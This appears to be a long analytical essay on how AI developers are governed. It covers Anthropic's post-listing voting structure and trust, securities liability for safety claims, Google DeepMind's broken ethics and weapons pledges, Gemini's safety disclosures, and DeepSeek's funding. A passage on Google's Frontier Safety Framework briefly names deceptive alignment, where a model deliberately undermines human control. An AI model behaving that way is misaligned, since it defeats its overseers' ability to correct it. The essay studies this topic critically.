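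Anthropic sold shares privately alongside its public offering, and several of its suppliers bought shares. Anthropic estimated that it kept about $117 billion from the two sales after fees (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The public investors got a claim on future profits but very little say in how Anthropic earns them.

### The five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
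|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general matters, including directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
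| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The Class F share gains votes as Anthropic issues more Class A shares. If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains about another billion votes. Anthropic can therefore keep selling stock to pay for computing power without the founders losing control.

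The founders can also give away most of their own shares and keep a majority of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Together they owned roughly a tenth of the company before the listing. (Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million Class N shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund make up about 5% of the company, so the founders' combined 1.7 billion shares make up about 10%.) After the donations they would own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

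### Who wins a vote

The founders' Class F share lets them outvote shareholders who want more caution as well as those who want faster launches. If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic restore its promise to pause, and every other Class A holder agreed, the founders could still defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%. They could defeat a proposal to cut safety testing in the same way. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

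The founders vote the share as a group. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public has real influence only when the founders are deadlocked. Seven founders can deadlock only if someone abstains, but six could also divide three against three.

The trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three. Outside investors elected one director before the listing but can no longer choose any.

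The trust can't run the company through its four seats, however. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found no obvious answer in the prospectus to who decides whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told him he had seen no explicit mandate that the decision go to the board.

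Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, two of the trust's directors. The report also notes that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic is therefore exempt from having a fully independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on that committee.

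Neither the trust's directors nor the founders can sell the company alone. Delaware law normally requires both the board and a majority of the votes to approve a merger, so either group could block one. A bidder also could not take over by the route Hart and Zingales describe in their theory of amoral drift, because even someone who bought every Class A share on Nasdaq could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

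### When the founders leave

Class F lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so after Class F lapses, the trust would still choose most directors and ordinary shareholders would choose the rest.

The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. Many companies once used this arrangement to resist takeovers, because a hostile buyer has to win several annual elections to gain control. At Anthropic, a buyer could win all of those elections and still hold only a minority of the seats.

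Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the company's mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, which are a much weaker protection.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

If Mowshowitz has read the October prospectus correctly, the trust controls most of the board only for as long as either the founders or the employees want it to.

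Employees take part through Class E stock. In September, before the prospectus appeared, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a class that would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes it as a vote on specified protections. On the prospectus's cover, Anthropic says only that the class votes on "certain limited matters" and that the trust "generally" has authority to elect its directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

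The November amendments kept this structure. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) compared the first amendment with the original and found the governance terms the same in substance. The third amendment changed when Anthropic planned to create Class E, from once the offering was complete to immediately before completion.

If Mowshowitz is right, the rules have changed since the charter of September 2026. loops found that under that charter, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust itself and of large majorities of several classes of stockholder. Before the listing, the known routes for amending the trust's powers also needed the support of outside investors. If founders and employees shared the power instead, the "kill switch" would no longer be held by the investors, who have the strongest financial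 reason to use it. The executives whom the trust is meant to supervise could then use it if their staff agreed.

How much this weakens the trust depends on Anthropic's staff. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's staff might be harder to persuade to support a risky launch. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Employees who believe this could make Class E a check on the founders, though they also own shares whose value depends on Anthropic's growth.

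### Spending commitments of $895 billion

Suppliers with signed contracts may matter more than public shareholders who can't outvote the founders. In its first amendment, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reports that they run for roughly two decades. Anthropic owed $121.3 billion of the total for Google's cloud services, up from the $114.5 billion it had stated a week earlier.

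Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. The financial commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

That comparison overstates the burden in one respect, because revenue was growing quickly and had reached about 12 times its level a year earlier. If Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion in equal amounts over 20 years, it would owe about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic has many other costs, and it made an operating loss in that quarter.

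Anthropic also has about $248 billion in cash, made up of $117 billion from the share sales and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October. That is enough for five and a half years of those equal payments, so Anthropic could easily pay its suppliers through a three-month delay. It could also use some of the idle training computers to serve customers or test the delayed model.

During a long pause, customers would leave if competitors kept releasing better models, but Anthropic's bills would stay the same. A company without large commitments to suppliers could respond by shrinking. Anthropic has promised suppliers so much money that it needs to remain very large, and neither the founders nor the trustees can cancel those contracts by vote.

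Some suppliers have more than one reason to want Anthropic to grow. Broadcom, which had already agreed to finance Anthropic's chip payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on 20 November. A long pause would threaten Broadcom's orders, the loans it had made and the value of that stock.

The listing, however, weakened Google's leverage. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion subject to conditions, and Rijo had earlier found that Google could tie its funding to revenue targets. When Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, the amount still available under that agreement fell to $10 billion. Anthropic keeps the money from that purchase even if a safety delay makes it miss a target.

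### What shareholders can do without votes

Shareholders can still sell their shares. A falling share price doesn't take cash from Anthropic, but it affects employees, the founders' wealth and the terms of the next fundraising.

An employee with 50,000 shares lost about $400,000 on paper between Thursday's close and Friday's. While Anthropic was private, employees learned a new price only every few months, at a funding round or a share sale. Now a delayed model could lower the value of everyone's shares the same afternoon, and a competitor could try to hire the unhappiest staff. But employees who can sell a few shares at a time have less to fear from any one decision than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when they were waiting for a single large sale that their board's decision had put at risk.

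A 10% fall in the share price from $83 would reduce the value of each founder's holding by about $2 billion. A founder who has pledged to donate 80% of their holding might worry less about personal wealth, or might worry just as much about losing money meant for charity.

The effect on fundraising is easier to calculate. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 560 million shares at Friday's price, but more than 830 million at $60. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than it has already ordered, so it may well raise money from investors again. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes in either case, but every existing owner's share of the profits would shrink more at the lower price.

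Quarterly reporting adds deadlines. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than its long-term orders, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Revenue still grew by 47% in three months. If safety tests delayed a launch from late March to early April, Anthropic would lose only a few weeks of sales, but its first-quarter results would look worse, and managers might be tempted to launch before the tests were finished.

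Founders with 50.1% of the votes can resist that temptation, and investors seem willing to accept such control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class have trailed them by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that Anthropic can attract capital without giving up founder control. They don't show that founder control improves performance, because strong companies may find it easier to insist on it.

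### When a false safety statement becomes a securities claim

Anthropic's private investors could already sue for fraud, but the listing let many more people sue and made some claims much easier to prove. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. People who bought the registered shares can sue if, when the statement took effect, it contained a false statement of an important fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

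Investors suing over a false statement don't have to prove that Anthropic knew it was false. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares. Those defendants can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 such banks when it filed in October, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The law therefore gives banks, which have no role in AI safety, a financial reason to check what Anthropic tells investors about it.

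Investors usually sue over later statements, such as a blog post or a quarterly report, under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, and that they relied on the deception when they bought or sold shares. The Commission can also bring its own case.

Vague assurances are usually safe from both kinds of lawsuit, because courts assume that reasonable investors don't rely on them. In 2017 a federal appeals court covering California dismissed a claim against Hewlett-Packard over its ethics code, although its chief executive had broken the code. The judges thought the code described how the company hoped people would behave. Courts would probably treat the "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus the same way. A statement that Anthropic had completed a particular test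 before a launch would not have this protection, because a court could check whether it was true.

Specific claims about safety can be costly, as a case from coal mining shows. Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and published favourable injury rates. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in 2010, shareholders sued, and a federal court in West Virginia let the case proceed. The company that had since bought Massey settled the suit for $265 million.

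Promises are harder to enforce than statements of fact. A company misleads investors if it makes a promise it doesn't intend to keep, but a sincere promise does not become fraud just because managers later change their minds. If Anthropic had been listed in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, the change alone would not have made the original promise false.

If a false safety claim came to light and the shares were worth $60 when investors sued, someone who had bought at the offering price of $83 could claim $23 per share. Someone who had paid $97 on the first day could claim the same amount, because section 11 damages exclude any part of the price above the offering price. Claims on all 980 million shares would total about $22.5 billion, more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, though Anthropic could reduce that by proving that other news had caused part of the fall.

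But the law compensates investors for losses on their shares, and members of the public harmed by a model have no claim under it. If Anthropic skipped a test it had described and launched early, and its shares rose, investors would have lost nothing. So the penalty L in the earlier inequality is largest after an accident or scandal, and may be close to zero while a dangerous shortcut is making money.

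Lawyers can also reduce the risk by having the company make fewer specific claims. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down in its filing how much it would sacrifice for safety. If so, securities law may have made Anthropic's statements more reliable but also led it to promise less.

### How many shares it takes to sue over the public benefit

Delaware's PBC statute also lets stockholders sue over the directors' balancing duty, whether or not the share price has fallen. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares between them to do so.

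At the offering price of $83 a share, the $2 million threshold is 24,097 shares. The statute uses the market value on the day the suit begins, so at Friday's closing price 22,495 shares would be enough. Before the listing, the minimum was a 2% holding, which would be roughly 340 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the offering price.

A group of 241 people with 100 shares each could therefore meet the threshold at a share price of $83. The directors' duty is as lenient as before, but shareholders worried about safety can now afford to bring a case. If the case survives the first hearings, Anthropic might have to hand over internal documents about a launch.

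### METR's access and the August risk report

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, although those examiners have legal authority and METR relies only on Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

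On 5 November, two weeks before the listing, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that the risk report Anthropic had published in August understated this acceleration.

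The criticism is good evidence that the evaluators are independent, since Anthropic had strong reason to want favourable reports that month. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a sensible precaution, though it means outsiders have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the strongest support for it.

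Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company meets if it either observes such progress or expects it. In its 2 November amendment to the filing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

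Securities law gave Anthropic a reason to settle the question before it sold shares. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already happened. METR's findings and the safety policy are equally plausible reasons for the change, and all three may have played a part. Anthropic published the August report voluntarily, outside any share offering, so the report shows what can happen without such pressure.

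### Slowing down, and the statement of 18 November

Anthropic disclosed the faster research in its prospectus and presented it there as its business plan. According to Mowshowitz, the plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems increasingly build their own successors, and Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down alone fits what Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He wanted laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern.

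On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had dropped in February. The Next Web named the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

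The central charge is accurate, since Anthropic described the same plan to its investors. Anthropic's defence is that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would continue, so the rules have to bind everyone. When Axios asked about its employees' fears a few days later, Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also said the company might slow down or hold back, which commits it to very little.

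Some evidence supports the argument from influence. In mid-November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside the company, a month after Anthropic announced its own arrangement. But METR had already spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. Embedded evaluators also cost a developer fairly little, so a rival's willingness to accept them is weak evidence that it would copy a pause.

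The statement did not noticeably reduce demand for the shares. Anthropic sold them above its estimated price range that day, and they rose 17% the next day, while protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. Investors may have disagreed with the signers, or they may have agreed but bought anyway because they expected racing ahead to be profitable.

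## Google DeepMind inside a listed company

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for about $600 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010 to build AGI. They wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control of the technology, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms.

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, the company had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. The LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* describes a company running short of money and a founder who disliked fundraising. Either way, DeepMind could choose between offers. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, believed that Google's offer was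 not the best financially. In remarks on the Oxford Martin School's website, he said that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised "a neutral ethics and safety board". Tallinn had not seen the negotiations himself. If he was right, the founders gave up some money in exchange for a safety pledge.

### What the founders obtained in 2014

Hodson learned from one person familiar with the deal that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. If DeepMind ever built AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology. A second source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on that board. Neither company has published the terms, and DeepMind would not answer questions about the agreement.

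In 2024 TIME reported another promise from the sale, that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. TIME did not report whether the promise was in writing.

| Reported promise | Evidence for it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| An independent ethics board | Tallinn and TIME | It met once, and Google's AI Principles soon replaced it |
| The board's control of any AGI | Hodson's anonymous source | Neither company has confirmed it |
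| No military or surveillance use | TIME | Google sold DeepMind's technology to armed forces through its cloud business |
| Operation as a separate entity | Hodson | Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams in 2023 |

In 2019, Hodson described the agreement as solid legal protection, while TIME's reporting suggests the board had already stopped meeting. Both could be right, because a contract can remain valid while nobody uses it. But a board whose main power begins only when AGI exists has little to do before then, and somebody must decide when AGI has been reached.

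In 2016 Suleyman, who led DeepMind's health division, publicly promised that patient data from British hospitals would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also set up a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that the data still could not be used in other Google products. The hospitals' own contracts with DeepMind therefore still gave them some protection, but the review panel had no power to stop the transfer. One of its members, Mike Bracken, had resigned a year earlier because he thought the panel was mostly for show, though its chair disagreed.

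### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. One proposal would have given DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Another would have made it a "global interest company" that served the public while Google kept access to DeepMind's inventions. Google refused and ended the talks in April 2021.

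The legal form mattered because it would have determined who could vote to replace DeepMind's directors. British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. If DeepMind had become one and Google had not controlled its membership, Google could no longer have replaced the directors but would have had to keep paying for the research. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, equal to about 3% of Alphabet's profit that year, and earned most of its income by selling services to other Alphabet companies.

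Google refused because it had paid for DeepMind and wanted to use what DeepMind invented. Competition is a poor explanation for the refusal, which came 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Competition much better explains the 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research team, because by then Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

### Why the promises depended on Google's goodwill

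Before the sale, the founders could refuse to sign. Afterwards, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and under British company law a sole shareholder can replace the directors and rewrite the company's rules. If Google broke its agreement with DeepMind, directors whom Google could dismiss would decide whether DeepMind should sue.

The founders might have had rights of their own if they had signed the agreement as sellers. But they now worked for Google, and part of their payment from the sale depended on staying. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet had postponed the founders' payout dates by two years. They would also have found it hard to show a court how a missed ethics board meeting had harmed them. WhatsApp's founders, who sold their company to Facebook the same year, also had to rely on their buyer.

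The parties could have let someone outside the company enforce the terms. For example, an independent foundation could have held a special share with a veto over military sales, or the right to buy DeepMind back after a breach. Nobody has reported a term like that. The later settlement between OpenAI and California is stronger in this respect because the state can go to court to enforce it.

The founders did have influence. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive at the time, was sympathetic. These advantages depended on particular people. Page stepped down as chief executive in December 2019, and Suleyman left the company in 2022.

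In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive to concentrate on science. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", but that his main priority was the plan for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) also quotes him as saying the company must operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Kavukcuoglu may care about safety as much as Hassabis does, but he did not negotiate the promises of 2014, and no public document obliges him to keep them.

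### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018 Google made a broader promise, its AI Principles, and this time it published the text. The company was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work and some had resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*), and Google had decided not to renew the contract.

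Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, acknowledged that the company would lose some government contracts. Greene (2018) stated the promise more broadly in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, writing that Google would not support the use of AI "for weaponized systems".

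The difference in wording became important as AI models became more general. The principal purpose of a targeting system is to help injure people. A model that writes emails, summarises intelligence reports and suggests targets has no such principal purpose, so Google could sell it to an army without clearly breaking the published rule, though the sale might break Greene's version.

In May 2024, before Google changed its AI principles, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations. They asked for an investigation, an end to military access to DeepMind's technology, and a new body to prevent such access in future. Three months later, according to TIME's sources, Google had done none of these things. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy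 AI for weapons or mass surveillance. But Google's cloud business sold the technology, and several employees told TIME that the business had little ability to see how government customers used it.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that this was just weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended President Trump's inauguration. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. It also pointed to global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to build AI that "supports national security".

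The post never mentions weapons or surveillance. Google promised instead to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to judge whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Google's point about general-purpose technology is a fair reason to rewrite a rule based on a product's principal purpose. But it could have written a rule about how customers use its products, and it did not explain why competition between countries required dropping a ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

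Employees complained on the company's internal message board. According to a Business Insider report carried by Kastle FM, one imagined Pichai asking Google's search engine "how to become weapons contractor?" There was no revolt on the scale of the one in 2018.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract includes the statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.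 He thought OpenAI's contract gave somewhat firmer protection, though OpenAI had published less of its text.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before Google confirmed it, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, later resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner discusses Hassabis's insistence that the AI Principles "haven't changed", although they had changed the year before. Hassabis may have meant that the underlying values were the same, but an outsider can check only the text. In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over military contracts, Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

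Some of DeepMind's British staff have tried to gain formal power through a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% backed the attempt in a vote of DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union. They asked Google to restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google did not recognise the union voluntarily. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 12 November two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to both supporters and opponents and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

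Winning recognition might not bring back the pledge. When the committee imposes recognition, British law requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could then recognise the union and decline to discuss weapons, though an organised workforce would find it easier to strike or to publicise a broken promise.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google has kept its pledges about testing better than its pledges about military use, with one disputed exception. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them and to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments. They could withhold details whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit.

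On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Within days anyone could use it for free. Google called the release experimental, said it had already tested the model for safety, and planned to publish a report when the model became generally available. On 16 April it published a six-page summary that critics found too short on detail to judge the tests. A more detailed version followed on 28 April.

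That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

Google has a reasonable defence on a literal reading, because the commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, but the critics have the better argument about the commitments' purpose. A model poses the same risks to the public whether or not its developer calls it experimental, and a developer that chooses the label also chooses when its duty to report begins. The dispute was about disclosure, and nobody showed that Google had skipped the tests. But for five weeks outsiders had almost no way to find out, which kept p close to zero while the model was newest.

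Google applies its own tests under its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In a transparency report to the OECD, Google distinguishes levels for misuse from levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. Google added procedures for deceptive alignment in February 2025, in the same post that announced the end of the weapons pledge. The security measures in that version were recommendations. Google also argues in the framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, that one developer's precautions achieve much less if others do not adopt them.

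Disclosure then improved when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and, the same month, published a separate report on how the model had performed against the framework. In its February responsibility report, Google (2026) explained that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, complements the reviews. These bodies may be more useful than an ethics board that met once, since they deal with actual launches, but they are much less independent than the neutral board that Tallinn described, because everyone on the council helps to run Google or its parent.

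### Shareholders, rivals and government customers

Alphabet's outside shareholders could not have forced any of these changes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together control a little over half the votes. Anthropic's founders have had similar control since its listing. Lévesque classifies Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, so its directors have no public mission to weigh against profit. Still, Page and Brin could have insisted on keeping the weapons pledge even if every other shareholder had objected.

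Google gave up one military contract, Project Maven, in 2018 and defended another, for Gemini, in 2026. The same two founders controlled the shareholder votes both times, and the company was larger and more profitable in 2026, so capital structure can't explain the difference.

Employees had less leverage in 2026. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made staff easier to ignore. A DeepMind researcher said employees' earlier leverage came from making controversial projects costly enough that "they are not worth it". That cost, L in the earlier inequality, had fallen.

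OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, and by the time Google signed, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) named eight companies on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google could reasonably expect the work to go elsewhere if it refused. It had also seen the government declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing, so it could have lost far more than one contract by doing the same.

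The government is the best explanation for the 2026 contract and probably an important one for the 2025 revision, since Google's own account refers to national security. Competition best explains why the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro were late, since waiting would have given OpenAI and others time to respond. Ownership is the best explanation only for Google's refusal to give DeepMind independence in 2021.

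For most of this period Google did not need outside money for AI, because advertising paid for it. Alphabet had about $73 billion of cash left over in 2024 after capital spending. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 and released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March, so a shortage of cash caused neither decision. Ample profits make a promise easier to keep, but they do not make the people in control value it more. Anthropic refused the terms that Google accepted, although it had far less money.

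Alphabet's financial cushion became much thinner in 2026. Fortune put its planned capital spending for the year at up to $205 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure, and The Next Web reported in October that this spending had pushed its free cash flow below zero. Alphabet is still very profitable and can borrow easily, so it could afford to hold back a Gemini model for three months. But it now has to cover part of its spending from savings or loans, and during a delay some of its new data centres would earn less than planned.

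## Three founder-controlled developers, DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Google dropped its pledge on weapons even though advertising paid for its AI and two founders controlled the votes. But Google was still part of a listed company with many other shareholders to consider. A developer funded by its founder, or whose investors have no votes, is a better test of whether freedom from investors makes safety pledges stronger.

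In the earlier inequality, such a founder has a smaller C, because no investor can demand worse terms during a delay. But freedom from investors does not raise p × L, the expected penalty for a breach. The pledge therefore depends almost entirely on V, the value that one person places on keeping it.

Cedar, a hypothetical developer, belongs entirely to its founder. It has promised to run three months of tests before launching a model. The tests will cost it $300 million, and no outsider could detect or punish a breach. The founder would give up $400 million to keep the promise, so Cedar waits. Then a rival announces a better model. The founder decides that keeping the promise is now worth only $250 million, and Cedar launches the same day. If the founder had signed a contract that made Cedar certain to owe a charity $100 million for a breach, keeping the promise would be worth $350 million,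 and Cedar would still wait. Cedar has no outside investors in either case, and only the contract binds it to its pledge.

### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in 2023. He already owned High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares using computer models, and High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). High-Flyer also supplied computers, having bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. Liang said in a 2023 interview that venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to sell their shares, which did not suit a company that put research first.

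DeepSeek used this freedom to give its models away. It publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. It promised much less about safety. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to the Seoul commitments that Google had signed.

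The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) cover safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* identifies the alliance as part of CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. The signers of the Seoul commitments also promised to set limits on risk, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within those limits. The Chinese commitments include no such limits, so a company could honour all of them and still release a dangerous model.

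For its first three years, DeepSeek had no outside investors and no deadline for repaying anyone, so Liang had the financial freedom to promise more on safety than he did. The company's main safety pledge was one that 16 other companies, including competitors, had also signed. Liang seems to have had little reason to go further, since nobody was asking him for reassurance.

### Investors without votes

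In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first outside funding round. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money, more than any other investor. The internet company Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

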